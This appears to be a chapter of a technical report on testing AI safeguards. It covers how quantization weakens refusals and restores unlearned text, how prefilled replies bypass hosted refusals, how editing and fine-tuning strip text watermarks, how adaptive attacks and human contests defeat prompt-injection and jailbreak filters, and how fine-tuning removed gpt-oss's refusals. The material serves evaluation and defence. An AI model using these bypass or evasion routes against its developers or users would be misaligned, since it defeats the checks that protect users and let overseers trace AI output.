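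Earlier audits disagreed about whether compression weakens refusals. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) helps explain why by comparing 4-bit copies of three small chat models with the originals. When given the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the standard 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued harmfully in 24.2% of cases, compared with 18.0% for the original. On 400 jailbreak prompts with no supplied opening, the 4-bit copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original (34.8% compared with 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. Qwen3-4B showed no significant change in either test.

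Kaya then added random errors of the same size as the rounding errors. These changed the models' behaviour by a few points in either direction and averaged out near zero, whereas halving or doubling the real rounding error changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding. Another common 4-bit format did not change the behaviour of either Qwen2.5-3B or Llama-3.2-3B. A publisher that tests one 4-bit copy therefore learns little about other copies, which strangers may make with different software.

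Individual answers are a poor guide because even an 8-bit copy, which predicts text almost exactly as the original does, changed the judged result on 3% to 10% of prompts while leaving the overall rate about the same. A tester needs to compare rates on the same prompts and include a copy whose rate shouldn't differ from the original's. A low rate of unsafe answers can also mislead. In the safety table of *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), one method cut Gemma-7B's unsafe answers from 6.9% to zero, but 99.8% of the model's answers were invalid.

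Hosts also use low precision. A model generating text keeps a cache of intermediate results for the tokens it has already processed, and serving software can store this cache at lower precision to save memory. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* tested eleven models on 1,894 prompts. Mistral-7B lost 15.2% of its refusals while a standard measure of text quality worsened by only 3%. The precision at which refusals began to fail varied between model families, so no single level was safe for all of them. Users of a hosted service can't change this setting, but the provider might change it to cut costs without repeating the safety tests.

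*Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss* (2025) proposes preserving refusals during compression, because repairing a model afterwards needs extra data and works only with some formats. Whoever compresses the model has to choose to use this method.

### Unlearned knowledge that comes back

*Unlearning* is further training that tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, such as the contents of a copyrighted book. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested several unlearning methods that also try to preserve the model's other abilities. The models retained an average of 21% of the targeted knowledge at full precision, and 83% after compression to 4 bits.

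Simple quantisation rounds each weight *w* in a group to the nearest multiple of a step:

> Q(w) = Δ · round(w / Δ), with Δ = max|w| / 2^(N−1) for N bits.

Suppose the largest weight in a group is 0.8 and unlearning moves another weight from 0.33 to 0.34. At 4 bits the rounding step is 0.1, and both values round to 0.3, so compression erases the change. At 8 bits the step is 0.00625 and the two values stay distinct. Unlearning methods make small changes to protect other abilities, which is why 4-bit rounding can erase so many of them.

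Two years later, *BFloat16 Writeback Freezing Makes LLM Unlearning Fragile to Wide-Gap Four-Bit Quantization* (Yuan and Yuan, 2026) traced much of this to the training code. By default, the code that Zhang and colleagues used stored weights in a 16-bit format, rounding each one to the nearest available value after every step. These values are farther apart for larger numbers, so most updates were too small to change the stored value, and 83% of the weights never changed. The changes were concentrated in weights close to zero, where some 4-bit formats round them away.

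Yuan and Yuan changed only this rounding, making it go up or down at random with probabilities based on the distance. On a set of news articles, the change cut the score for reproducing the text after 4-bit compression from 30.2 to 0.09. Those models had unlearned too aggressively, so the researchers repeated the comparison at earlier stopping points. At those points, compression raised the score by 24.9 points with the old rounding and by 2.1 with the new. With the old rounding, compression barely changed the model's score on factual questions about the articles (49.4 before, 48.4 after), so it mainly restored the wording.

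This resembles the random-seed fault behind TAR's early results, except that here the fault made the defence look weaker than it needed to be. The fault could also disappear unnoticed, because one widely used unlearning library stores weights this way on a single graphics card but uses a more precise format on several. Two teams could therefore run the same code and reach different conclusions.

Newer methods survive compression better. With the method in *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026), the score for facts from the news articles rose from 19.4 to 28.8 at 4 bits, still below the 35.4 of a model retrained without the articles. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) also reports 4-bit results close to those at full precision. However, surviving compression is a modest standard, since an attacker can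 also fine-tune the model.

### What a host can enforce

A publisher of model weights can't enforce any of the conditions in this section. It can only train and test the model so that its refusals depend less on them.

| Condition | Hosted provider | Publisher of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Template | Can enforce it by adding the markers on its own server and removing any that users type | Can train and test on altered formats |
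| System prompt | Can keep its own prompt in place, but users can argue with it | Can test without one |
| Start of the reply | Can enforce it by rejecting supplied openings | Can train refusals that recover from a bad start |
| Sampling | Can fix or limit the settings, but users can still ask again | Can test several settings with many replies each |
| Precision | Can enforce it against users, but has to retest after its own changes | Can test and release common compressed copies |

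A provider that can enforce a condition may not do so. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, Google's and Anthropic's interfaces blocked changes to the template but let users write the start of the model's reply, and attack success rates reached 91.0% for Google and 80.0% for Anthropic. Qi and colleagues noted at the time that Anthropic offered this as a feature, for "better steerability". Developers use it for ordinary purposes, such as making a reply begin in a required format. In February 2026, Struppek and colleagues wrote that several providers' interfaces still supported it.

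A provider can withdraw the feature for one model and keep it for another, and a company that hosts someone else's open-weight model decides for itself whether to offer it. An evaluator who lists the start of the reply as an enforced condition should therefore send a request with a supplied opening to the exact model and interface in the claim, and record the date the server rejected it.

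## Testing watermarks when the user controls the software

Like refusal-gated decoding, most text watermarks work only if the user's software runs them. The sampling software adds the mark while it picks tokens, so the weights don't contain it. A watermark should let others recognise a model's text, so the harm in a claim of the form harm(*a*) ≤ *t* is here the share of the model's texts that the detector misses after attack *a*. The detector will also flag some texts that the model didn't write, so the claim needs a limit on these false positives too.

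### How a sampling watermark works

The easiest scheme to analyse is the green list, which John Kirchenbauer and colleagues introduced in 2023. Before each token, the software combines the previous token with a secret key and uses the result to pick a random-looking share γ of the vocabulary, the "green" tokens. It adds a bonus δ to the model's scores for those tokens, then turns the scores into probabilities. If the green tokens had a total probability of *P*, they now have

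> P · e^δ / (P · e^δ + 1 − P).

When *P* is 50%, a bonus of 0.62 raises it to about 65%. Readers don't notice, because the green list changes with every token. If the model is almost certain of a next token that isn't green, the bonus has little effect, raising a *P* of 1% to less than 2%. The watermark is therefore weak in sums, book titles and much computer code.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green tokens. If *g* of *T* tokens are green, the test statistic is

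> z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ)).

The numerator is the number of green tokens beyond what chance would give, and the denominator is the standard deviation of that number in unmarked text. For 200 tokens with γ = 0.5, chance gives 100 green tokens with a standard deviation of about 7.1, so a text with 130 has z = 30/7.1 ≈ 4.2. Fewer than one unmarked text in 50,000 would score that high. If the green share stays at 65%, z grows with the square root of the length, from 2.1 at 50 tokens to 6.0 at 400.

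Other schemes leave the model's probabilities alone and change only the source of randomness. In the version computer scientist Scott Aaronson proposed in 2022, the software uses the key and the preceding tokens to assign each candidate token a number *r* between 0 and 1, then picks the token with the highest *r*^(1/*p*), where *p* is the model's probability for it. Across many keys, each token still comes up with probability *p*, but the chosen tokens tend to have high values of *r*, which the detector can check. The formula for z no longer applies, but the detector still adds up small amounts of evidence from many tokens, so short texts and edits cause the same trouble.

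### What editing does to the score

Suppose someone who doesn't know the key replaces a quarter of the 200 tokens at random. Each new token is green only by chance, and so is the token after it, because the software chose that token's green list using the token that was replaced. A token still provides evidence of the watermark only if neither it nor the token before it was replaced, which has probability 0.75² ≈ 0.56. The excess falls from 30 green tokens to about 17, and z from 4.2 to about 2.4.

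As Gu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, point out, an edit affects the scores of *k* + 1 tokens if each mark depends on the *k* tokens before it. For a share *r* of tokens replaced at random, this gives

> z_after ≈ z_before · (1 − r)^(k + 1).

With *k* = 4, the same edit would leave a z of only about 1.0. Setting *k* to zero makes the mark much harder to edit away, but the green list is then the same everywhere, so an attacker with enough output can work out what is on it.

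Whether a z of 2.4 counts as a detection depends on the threshold. If the tester accepts false positives on 1% of unmarked texts, the threshold is 2.33, and the detector would catch about half of the texts edited this way. At 0.1%, the threshold is 3.09 and it would catch about a quarter. Replacing one unbroken block of 50 tokens instead would leave z at about 3.2, because only one surviving token follows a replaced one. A tester should therefore report the pattern of edits as well as the number of words changed.

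Extra length can offset the effect of editing on detection. With a quarter of the tokens replaced, a text of about 630 tokens would have the same z as the original 200. This calculation assumes random replacement for convenience, but a person or program rewriting a text won't choose words at random. Paraphrases also tend to keep short runs of the original wording, so a detector may still find the mark in a long paraphrase. *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) tested paraphrasing, swapped synonyms, pasting into other text, and translation into another language and back. The damage from translation varied with the quality of the translation software, so results from an old translator may not apply to a new one.

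### What detection needs

For a detector to recognise AI text, four conditions have to hold:

1. The writer used a model whose provider marks its output.
2. The software that ran the model applied the mark.
3. Nobody changed the text much afterwards.
4. The person who wants to check the text can use the detector.

No provider can enforce the first or third condition, because a user can choose an unmarked model or use one to rewrite the text. A hosted provider can enforce the second, and it decides who gets access to the detector. An attacker with access can keep editing a text until the detector stops finding the mark, but restricting access leaves most readers unable to check for one. *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) describes AI companies restricting access by keeping their detectors and keys under tight control.

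Once the weights are published, the second condition holds only if users choose to comply. Someone with the weights can compute the model's probabilities and sample from them without the watermark, so they don't need to find the key or edit the text.

Stable Diffusion is the best-known early example. The script that its developers published with the model in 2022 added an invisible watermark to each finished picture. This step was separate from the model, so users could delete it from the script, and people who wrote their own software for the model could leave it out.

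### Marks in the weights

A developer who wants to watermark the output of an open-weight model has to change the weights so that ordinary sampling produces the watermark. Gu and colleagues did this by distillation, which trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". Their teacher was Llama 2 7B with a watermarking sampler, and the student began as a copy of the same model. In one version, the student learned to reproduce the teacher's probabilities as altered by the watermark. In the other, it trained on 640,000 texts that the teacher had generated. Both versions worked for strong watermarks, where the median text scored higher than 99.99% of unmarked text would. Subtler watermarks were harder to learn. Fine-tuning the student on normal text could also remove the watermark.

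The second version needs only the teacher's output, so an outsider could use it to copy a hosted model's watermark and then write damaging text that seems to come from that model. Gu and colleagues demonstrated this on a chat model. They concluded that a watermark can help show that some language model wrote a text, but nobody should use it to blame a particular model.

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025), Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues tested whether such marks survive the changes people ordinarily make to downloaded models. They marked Llama-2-7B in several ways, modified it, and generated 100 texts of 200 tokens after each modification. The table covers three of the marks: a green list taught by distillation, a layer of random biases added at the end of the model (Unremovable), and random noise added to some existing weights (GaussMark). The figures are the share of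 texts detected when the detector also flags 5% of unmarked texts.

| Change to the marked model | Distilled green list | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| Quantisation to 4 bits (one common format) | 98% | 99% | 97% |
| Half of the weights set to zero | 100% | not tested | 97% |
| Equal merge with the unmarked original | 50% | 93% | 68% |
| 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 35% | 24% | 48% |
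| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 22% | 23% | 29% |
| 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics | 55% | 51% | 66% |

Quantisation hardly affected the marks, although it sometimes weakens refusals and can restore unlearned text. Fine-tuning damaged them much more, even though none of it was designed to remove a watermark. A person who adapts a model to their own field may therefore erase the mark without knowing it was there. The mathematics row overstates how well the marks survive, because the test texts were news articles. Detection was considerably worse when Gloaguen and colleagues tested on mathematics instead.

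The watermark in Unremovable has another weakness that the fine-tuning tests don't show. Common open-weight models have no bias layer where the watermark adds one, so a user can recognise the added layer and switch it off. Like SpecDef's cancelling layers, the watermark depends on the attacker keeping the released model's structure.

More training improved detection, but not enough. On the much smaller GPT-2, Gloaguen and colleagues increased the data for distilling the watermark from about 40 million tokens to about 9 billion. This raised the detection rate after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text from 73% to 84%, with the false positive rate still at 5%. They warn that the method would be expensive on large models and may not work as well on them.

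The best recent results come from Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, published in August. OpenStamp changes only the last layer of the model, a matrix *U* that turns the model's internal activations *h* into a score for every token. The developer releases

> U′ = U + G · S · P

instead of *U*. *P* maps the activations so that passages with similar meanings end up close together, *S* uses the result to select from a fixed set of green lists, and *G* adds the bonus for the selected list. A paraphrase should then lead to roughly the same list as the original wording. To detect the mark, the developer measures how much more probable the text is under the marked model than under the original:

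> score = (1/T) · Σ log [ P_marked(x_t | x_<t) / P_original(x_t | x_<t) ].

On Llama-2-7B, OpenStamp detected at least 99.9% of unedited texts with 1% false positives, and 90.7% after another language model had paraphrased them. A distilled green list detected 60.2% of the paraphrased texts. On Mistral-7B, OpenStamp detected 79.1% of paraphrased texts and the distilled green list detected 59.6%. Without *P*, OpenStamp's detection of paraphrased texts fell to 76.2% on Llama and 73.2% on Mistral, so the mapping by meaning helped.

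Bakshi and colleagues also fine-tuned the marked Llama model to follow instructions, which is a very common thing to do with a released model. Detection then depended on what the model wrote about:

| Mark | News-style text | Answers to instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled green list | 95.2% | 9.0% |
| GaussMark | 77.5% | 30.1% |
| Unremovable | 96.5% | 70.7% |
| OpenStamp | 100.0% | 69.9% |

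The distilled watermark had nearly vanished from the kind of text people would use the new model for, but a test on news text alone would have suggested that it was almost intact.

When Bakshi and colleagues tried to remove the watermarks by training on web text, all of them weakened, but OpenStamp's lasted longest. This main removal test used parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which often leaves the last layer, where OpenStamp puts its watermark, unchanged. In Gloaguen and colleagues' experiments, the distilled watermark was detectable in 22% of texts after 2,500 steps of full fine-tuning, compared with 52% after parameter-efficient fine-tuning. A claim that OpenStamp resists fine-tuning needs a test with full fine-tuning too. To check that an attacker can't easily replace the last layer, Bakshi and colleagues reset it and retrained it on 800 million tokens, and the model still wrote very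 poor text.

OpenStamp works only if the developer keeps the original last layer private, because anyone who has that layer can restore it and remove the watermark. It therefore can't protect a model whose unmarked weights are already public, as they are for both models in the main experiments. The distribution of scores for unmarked text also varies with the source of the text, so a threshold that gives 1% false positives on news articles may give a different rate on school essays. The z-test for green lists avoids this problem.

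### What European law asks for

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. It requires providers of generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video in a form that machines can detect. Systems launched before that date got a transition period. The marking methods must be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as this is technically feasible", allowing for the type of content, the cost and the state of the art. The Act doesn't specify what share of texts a detector must still recognise after an attack.

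The EU AI Act exempts many free and open-source systems from its other duties, but not from Article 50. The Apache Software Foundation's *EU AI Act and copyright* calls Article 50 the most relevant provision for contributors to Apache's software. A developer can mark what its own service generates. If it also publishes the weights, only a watermark built into them can mark what other people generate, and the ones tested so far often disappear after ordinary fine-tuning.

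A voluntary code of practice from June 2026 sets out how companies can meet these duties. About 190 organisations have signed it, including Anthropic, which signed as a provider of both models and complete systems. *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists Anthropic's commitments under the code, which include marking the output of new models from launch and giving regulators, police, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers, schools and civil society groups access to its detector.

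The usual mark for files is a Content Credential, a signed note in the metadata that records where the file came from and follows an open standard called C2PA. The signature makes changes to the note detectable, but anyone can remove the whole note, and a screenshot or a change of format will remove it by accident. OpenAI therefore adds a SynthID watermark to its images, so that some signal may survive when the metadata doesn't. OpenAI acknowledges that compression, cropping and noise can degrade that watermark too, so its checker may find nothing in a picture that its own models made. The European Commission's study of images and video (2026), a companion to its *Technical Solutions for Marking and Detecting AI-Generated Text Content* (2026), also covers fingerprinting, in which the provider keeps a compact description of each output and compares later files with it. Fingerprinting doesn't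 require a mark to survive, but the provider must have seen the output, so it can't work for pictures that people generate on their own computers.

### Claude's text mark

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method in the same family as Aaronson's. Anthropic applies the watermark worldwide because the company has no durable way to limit it to one region. It covers Claude's own apps, the API, and Claude models on Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds. For most of these models, users can't replace the sampler that adds the watermark.

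An evaluator should check even a hosted service, because customers can sometimes change settings that the watermark depends on. Anthropic's servers run the sampler for six older models, including Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, but the text may not reliably carry the watermark when the customer changes certain sampling settings from their defaults. A test at default settings would miss this.

Anthropic acknowledges that its watermark is weak in short passages, factual statements and code. Light editing will probably leave some of the watermark, but a complete rewrite removes it. A positive result means only that Claude probably processed the text. If a person wrote an essay and asked Claude to translate it, every paragraph of the translation would contain the watermark. If Claude only corrected the grammar, it may have changed too few words for the watermark to be detected.

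Anthropic adds that it is debatable whether a completely rewritten text still counts as AI-generated. That is a fair point if a person does the rewriting. If another language model does it, the text is still AI-generated, but Claude's detector won't find Claude's watermark. It also can't detect a watermark added by the other model, because each company has its own key.

### OpenAI's and Mistral's text marks

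OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules*, published on 5 October 2026, describes text watermarking as an early technology "with significant limitations". *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that OpenAI planned to mark eligible text from ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex in the EU over the following weeks, with no change by default elsewhere. Business customers and developers who use the programming interface can switch the mark on for some models. It is off by default, so a customer who wants unmarked text doesn't have to attack anything.

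With a target of 1% false positives, OpenAI's detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95% of 400-token ones. Detection was substantially lower for mathematics, where the model has less choice of words. Changing a quarter of the words reduced detection to 17%. If the 80% and 17% figures are for passages of the same length, the formula for random edits gives a similar drop, from 80% to about 16%, for any mark that depends on the two preceding tokens. Theاfall therefore need not reflect a weakness specific to OpenAI's method.

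False positives make up a larger share of flags as the detection rate falls. Suppose a teacher checks 1,000 passages of 200 tokens, of which 100 came from a marked model. The detector would flag about 80 of those and 9 of the other 900, so about one flag in ten would be wrong. If everyone who used the model had changed a quarter of the words, the detector would flag 17 marked passages and the same 9 unmarked ones, so about a third of the flags would be wrong. OpenAI says it restricts the detector to approved researchers and expert organisations because it can miss marks and produce false positives.

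Mistral's *Keyrings and TextOrca*, from 2 December 2026, reports better detection. On 256-token passages, with a stricter limit of 0.1% false positives, its detector found 91% to 95% of marked texts. Mistral's method beat OpenAI's in Mistral's tests, while in OpenAI's own comparisons, OpenAI's method had matched or beaten the others tested, including SynthID. Mistral compared the methods at settings that reduced the variety of the model's output equally. This is a sensible control, since it is easy to make a mark stronger if the text is allowed to become more repetitive.

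Mistral has also had a computer check the proofs of its method's guarantees. They show that the mark leaves the probabilities at each step unchanged, and that the detector doesn't understate how often unmarked text would score as high by chance. These assurances are stronger than those for most of the safeguards in earlier sections. But the proofs cover text from Mistral's sampler, which adds the mark, and someone who downloads one of Mistral's open models can use a different sampler.

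### Marks that catch only ordinary use

A month before the European rules applied, the software engineer Sean Goedecke published *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove* (2026). He grants that watermarking has several partial solutions but expects all of them to be easy to defeat. The evidence supports him in the case of people determined to hide their use of AI. They can choose an unmarked model, run an open one with an ordinary sampler or have a second model rewrite the text, and none of this takes much skill.

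Many people have no reason to avoid a watermark. They paste a chatbot's reply into an email or a product page and don't care who knows. A mark that survives copying will identify much of this text if the passages are long enough. As with MITRE's client-side checks, a safeguard that attackers can avoid may still be useful for everyone else. But as watermarks become more common, readers may start to assume that a person wrote any unmarked text. Anthropic and OpenAI both warn that a missing mark doesn't show this, and people who hide their use of AI would gain most from the mistake.

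How much evasion matters depends on the purpose. A university that uses the mark to discipline students will mainly catch those who edited least, along with a few who wrote their own work. A website that wants to know how much of its text comes from a marked model is in a better position, because it doesn't need to be right about any single passage. If the detector flags a share *F* of 200-token passages, finds 80% of marked ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, the estimated share of marked passages is

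> (F − 0.01) / (0.80 − 0.01).

When 8.9% of passages are flagged, the estimate is 10%. Editing and models without watermarks would both make this estimate too low, so the website could publish it as a minimum if it had measured the false positive rate on its own kind of text.

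## Checking the evaluation harness

An evaluation harness can stand in for the attacker in two ways. When it tests a defence, it supplies the attacks, often a fixed list of prompts that worked on earlier models. When it tests what a model can do, it supplies the agent software, which lets the model run programs, read the results and try again. Real attackers can write their own attacks and agent software. A safety claim based on the harness's score assumes that they won't, or that they would do no better than the testers did.

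### The precedent from image classifiers

Researchers who study image classifiers ran into the problem with fixed attacks years ago. An adversarial example is a picture with a small change that makes a classifier mislabel it. For a picture *x* with correct label *y*, the attacker looks for

> the change δ that maximises loss(x + δ, y), with no pixel changing by more than ε.

The usual attack follows the gradient, which shows how to alter each pixel to raise the loss. Many early defences made the gradient useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. For example, if a defence rounds every pixel to one of a few values, a tiny change to a pixel usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is then zero and a standard attack makes no progress, although a slightly larger change might still fool the classifier. In 2018, Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined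 nine defences from a leading conference and found that seven relied on effects like this. They broke six of the seven completely and the other partly.

Developers then began to run their own adaptive attacks, but these were often weak. In 2020, Florian Tramèr and colleagues broke thirteen defences whose developers had tried to test them adaptively.

Some defences looked strong only because the attack was badly tuned. A gradient attack needs a step size, and the attack fails if the tester keeps a bad default. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed AutoAttack, also from 2020, to take this choice away from the tester. It adjusts the step size as it runs and combines four attacks, one of which doesn't use gradients. A picture counts as safe only if the classifier labels it correctly after all four. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models, and in all but one case they found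 lower accuracy than the developers had reported. But AutoAttack is a fixed suite, so a defence can resist its four attacks and still fail against a different one.

### Twelve defences for language models

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) argues that research on language models has overlooked this history. Developers usually test a defence with published jailbreaks or a generic automated attack run on a small budget. One reason is that automated attacks work less well on text than on images. One common attack needs about 256,000 queries to optimise 20 tokens.

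Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 defences, some against jailbreaks and others against *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in an email or web page to make an AI agent that reads it act for them instead of its user. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model on known attacks, four use a separate model to filter suspicious text, and two rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. For each defence, the researchers chose the attack methods that seemed most likely to work. The options were gradient-based optimisation, reinforcement learning (which trains an attacking model by rewarding success), automated search and human attackers. The automated methods used the result of each attempt to improve the next.

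Attack success rates reached at least 90% for ten of the 12 defences, though the developers of most of the 12 had originally reported rates near zero. The rate for PIGuard, a filter, was 71%. For Data Sentinel, the researchers instead measured how accurately the hijacked model did the attacker's task, and accuracy was over 80%.

The table shows results for seven of the defences on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for AI agents. The fixed attack is a template that comes with AgentDojo, and the adaptive attack is the automated search.

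| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, fixed | Gemini 2.5 Pro, adaptive | GPT-5 Mini, fixed | GPT-5 Mini, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting (prompt) | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching (prompt) | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 15% | 90% | 0% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
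| Model Armor (filter) | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| MELON (secret) | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even with no defence. A developer who tested only that combination could add a useless defence and truthfully report an attack success rate of 0%. Testers should therefore run the harness's attacks on the undefended model first. If the attacks fail there, the test can't show whether the defence works.

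The paper concludes that the prompt-based defences don't make models more robust. That fits the Gemini results, but on GPT-5 Mini, Spotlighting lowered the adaptive attack's success rate from 75% to 47%. With about 80 test cases, chance alone probably doesn't explain the drop, but the search also varies a lot from run to run, and the researchers ran it only once per case. They expect a bigger search budget would defeat GPT-5 Mini too, but they didn't test this. PIGuard did best with Gemini, but it also cut the agent's completion rate on ordinary tasks from 74% to 39%.

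Comparisons within the table are reasonably fair, except that the Protect AI row leaves out some attack goals. It isn't fair to compare results across the whole study, because Nasr and colleagues mostly followed each defence's original test procedure. They warn that the results for different defences are not necessarily comparable. For example, their 100% attack success rate against circuit breaking was on a set of harmful requests, so it doesn't show that circuit breaking is worse than PIGuard.

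### What the attackers could see and do

The study distinguishes between attackers who can see everything inside the model, those who can see only the probabilities it assigns to its outputs, and those who can see only the finished text. When the search attacked a filter, it received the filter's confidence score as well as its verdict. Anyone who downloads an open filter can get that score, but a provider that runs a filter on its own servers can withhold it. A claim about a filter whose score is withheld needs a separate test without the score.

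Secrecy protected MELON only partly. On Llama-3.3-70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without being told how MELON works, and 95% of the time with full knowledge of it. The researchers assumed that attackers have plenty of computing power, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort it would take. Successful searches often took little effort, with a median of between 13 and 110 queries depending on the model and defence.

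More than 500 people took part in the human contest, which had 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes. They could watch the agent's reasoning and actions, but they didn't know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. They beat every challenge. People and the automated search both attempted 29 scenarios. At least one person succeeded in each, while the search succeeded in 69%. This comparison favours people because it sets hundreds of them against a single run of the search. Only three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

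The success rate of individual submissions is a poor measure of a defence. In one challenge on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 23.8% of submissions succeeded with the PromptGuard filter in place and 9.3% without it. The filter is unlikely to have helped the attackers. The contest rewarded the shortest successful text, so people had a reason to keep submitting variations on attacks that already worked. The two groups of attackers may also have differed in skill.

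A harness can overstate an attack's success as well as understate it. The reinforcement-learning attacker sometimes raised its score without achieving the attack's aim, so Nasr and colleagues checked the attacks by hand. An automated scorer is also a model that an attacker can fool, and an adaptive attack is more likely to exploit its errors than a fixed list of attacks is.

The search experiments deliberately left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the agent decides on its sequence of actions before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions hidden in that text can't add new actions, so the attack was bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems work only for tasks that the agent can plan in advance, and they make the agent less useful. But they protect the user by enforcing a limit on the agent's actions, whereas most of the 12 tested defences depend on a model recognising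 or ignoring malicious text. The study's results are mainly evidence against defences that depend on the model in this way.

### The evaluator's agent software

Tests of dangerous capabilities ask how much a model could help an attacker. The score depends on the agent software around the model, and an attacker can improve that software. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, measured how much this adds for an attacker with a small budget. (Boyi Wei also worked on the re-tests of RepNoise and TAR.)

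The experiments used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open-weight model from 2024, and capture-the-flag challenges, which are security puzzles whose answer is a hidden string of text. The attacker could change the number of attempts, the number of steps in each attempt, the prompt, the model's training and the agent's workflow, but could not get help from experts or stronger models.

The number of attempts has a large effect on such scores. If an agent solves a task in *c* of *n* runs, the chance that at least one of *k* runs drawn from them succeeds is

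> pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* runs from *n*. An agent that solves a task in 3 of 12 runs scores 25% when it gets one attempt and 84% when it gets five. Neither figure is wrong, but they describe different attackers.

With the original software and one attempt, the agent solved 58% of the 36 test challenges on average. Eight hours of computing on one data-centre graphics card, costing less than $36, raised this by more than 40%, to above 81%. The higher figure can include repeated attempts, which probably explain much of the gain. If every attempt had an independent 58% chance of success, allowing a second attempt would raise the success rate to 1 − 0.42² ≈ 82%. Real challenges differ in difficulty, so retrying helps less than that. Revising the prompt after each failure did better than just trying again.

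Whether an attacker can retry depends on the target. Someone searching for a flaw in a program on their own computer can start over as often as they like, but a login page may lock the account after a few failures. The lock enforces a limit on retries, so the one-attempt score is the relevant one in that case. The attacker can still prepare beforehand. Wei and colleagues improved the model's performance on new challenges by training it on 33 of its own successful runs, although too much of this training made its attempts more alike, which reduced the benefit of retrying.

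Wei and colleagues compared seven earlier evaluations, including OpenAI's for o3 and Anthropic's for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. None let the attacker revise the prompt, retrain the model or redesign the workflow. Wei and colleagues recommend that evaluators at least increase the number of attempts and steps until scores level off, and show that this has happened. That is good advice, but a score that has levelled off with one set of agent software may rise again with another. The percentages are also out of date, since current models are far more capable.

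### OpenAI's attack on its own model

Before releasing its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI took on the role of attacker. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical skill, good training software, relevant data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but unable to build such a model from scratch. They first trained gpt-oss to stop refusing unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero while preserving its general ability. They then trained it further in biology, with access to a web browser, and in cybersecurity.

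One biology test shows why the released model was the wrong thing to measure. The model scored zero on long-form questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. After the training, it scored above the human expert baseline of about 20%. It still did worse than experts on tests of finding mistakes in laboratory protocols.

OpenAI compared the attacked model with o3, a proprietary model it had judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. A model reaches that threshold in biology if it can give novices meaningful help towards creating known biological threats. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the attacked model beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the rest. In tests with the non-profit SecureBio, the two did about equally well on average, and the attacked model scored about three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, an earlier open-weight model.

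Cybersecurity training made little difference. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed because it managed its time poorly and made mistakes with its tools. Neither training on another model's successful runs nor a simple change to the agent software added more than four percentage points. Wei and colleagues found a large gain, but OpenAI's scores allowed 12 attempts per challenge, so they already included much of the benefit of retrying. The models also differed, and gpt-oss had already been trained extensively as an agent.

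Wallace and colleagues list several things that could have made their attack too weak. The training dataset was small and contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. The agent software was basic. They didn't try to restore the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out before the first stage of training. They also left out self-improvement, the third risk that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far from dangerous in that area.

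The researchers also did not give the other open-weight models this training, which made gpt-oss look worse by comparison. The real difference may have been smaller than it appeared. OpenAI relied partly on this difference in deciding to release the model, reasoning that gpt-oss added little to what people could already download. Wallace and colleagues themselves point out that this reasoning is weak because a series of releases can each add only a little and together reach a dangerous level. As with a cloaked photo, attackers can also use methods that appear after the release.

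### Measuring the gap

Most developers don't have OpenAI's budget. *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, from the research group FAR.AI, offers a cheaper test that removes a model's refusals and measures it before and after. It estimates

> effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

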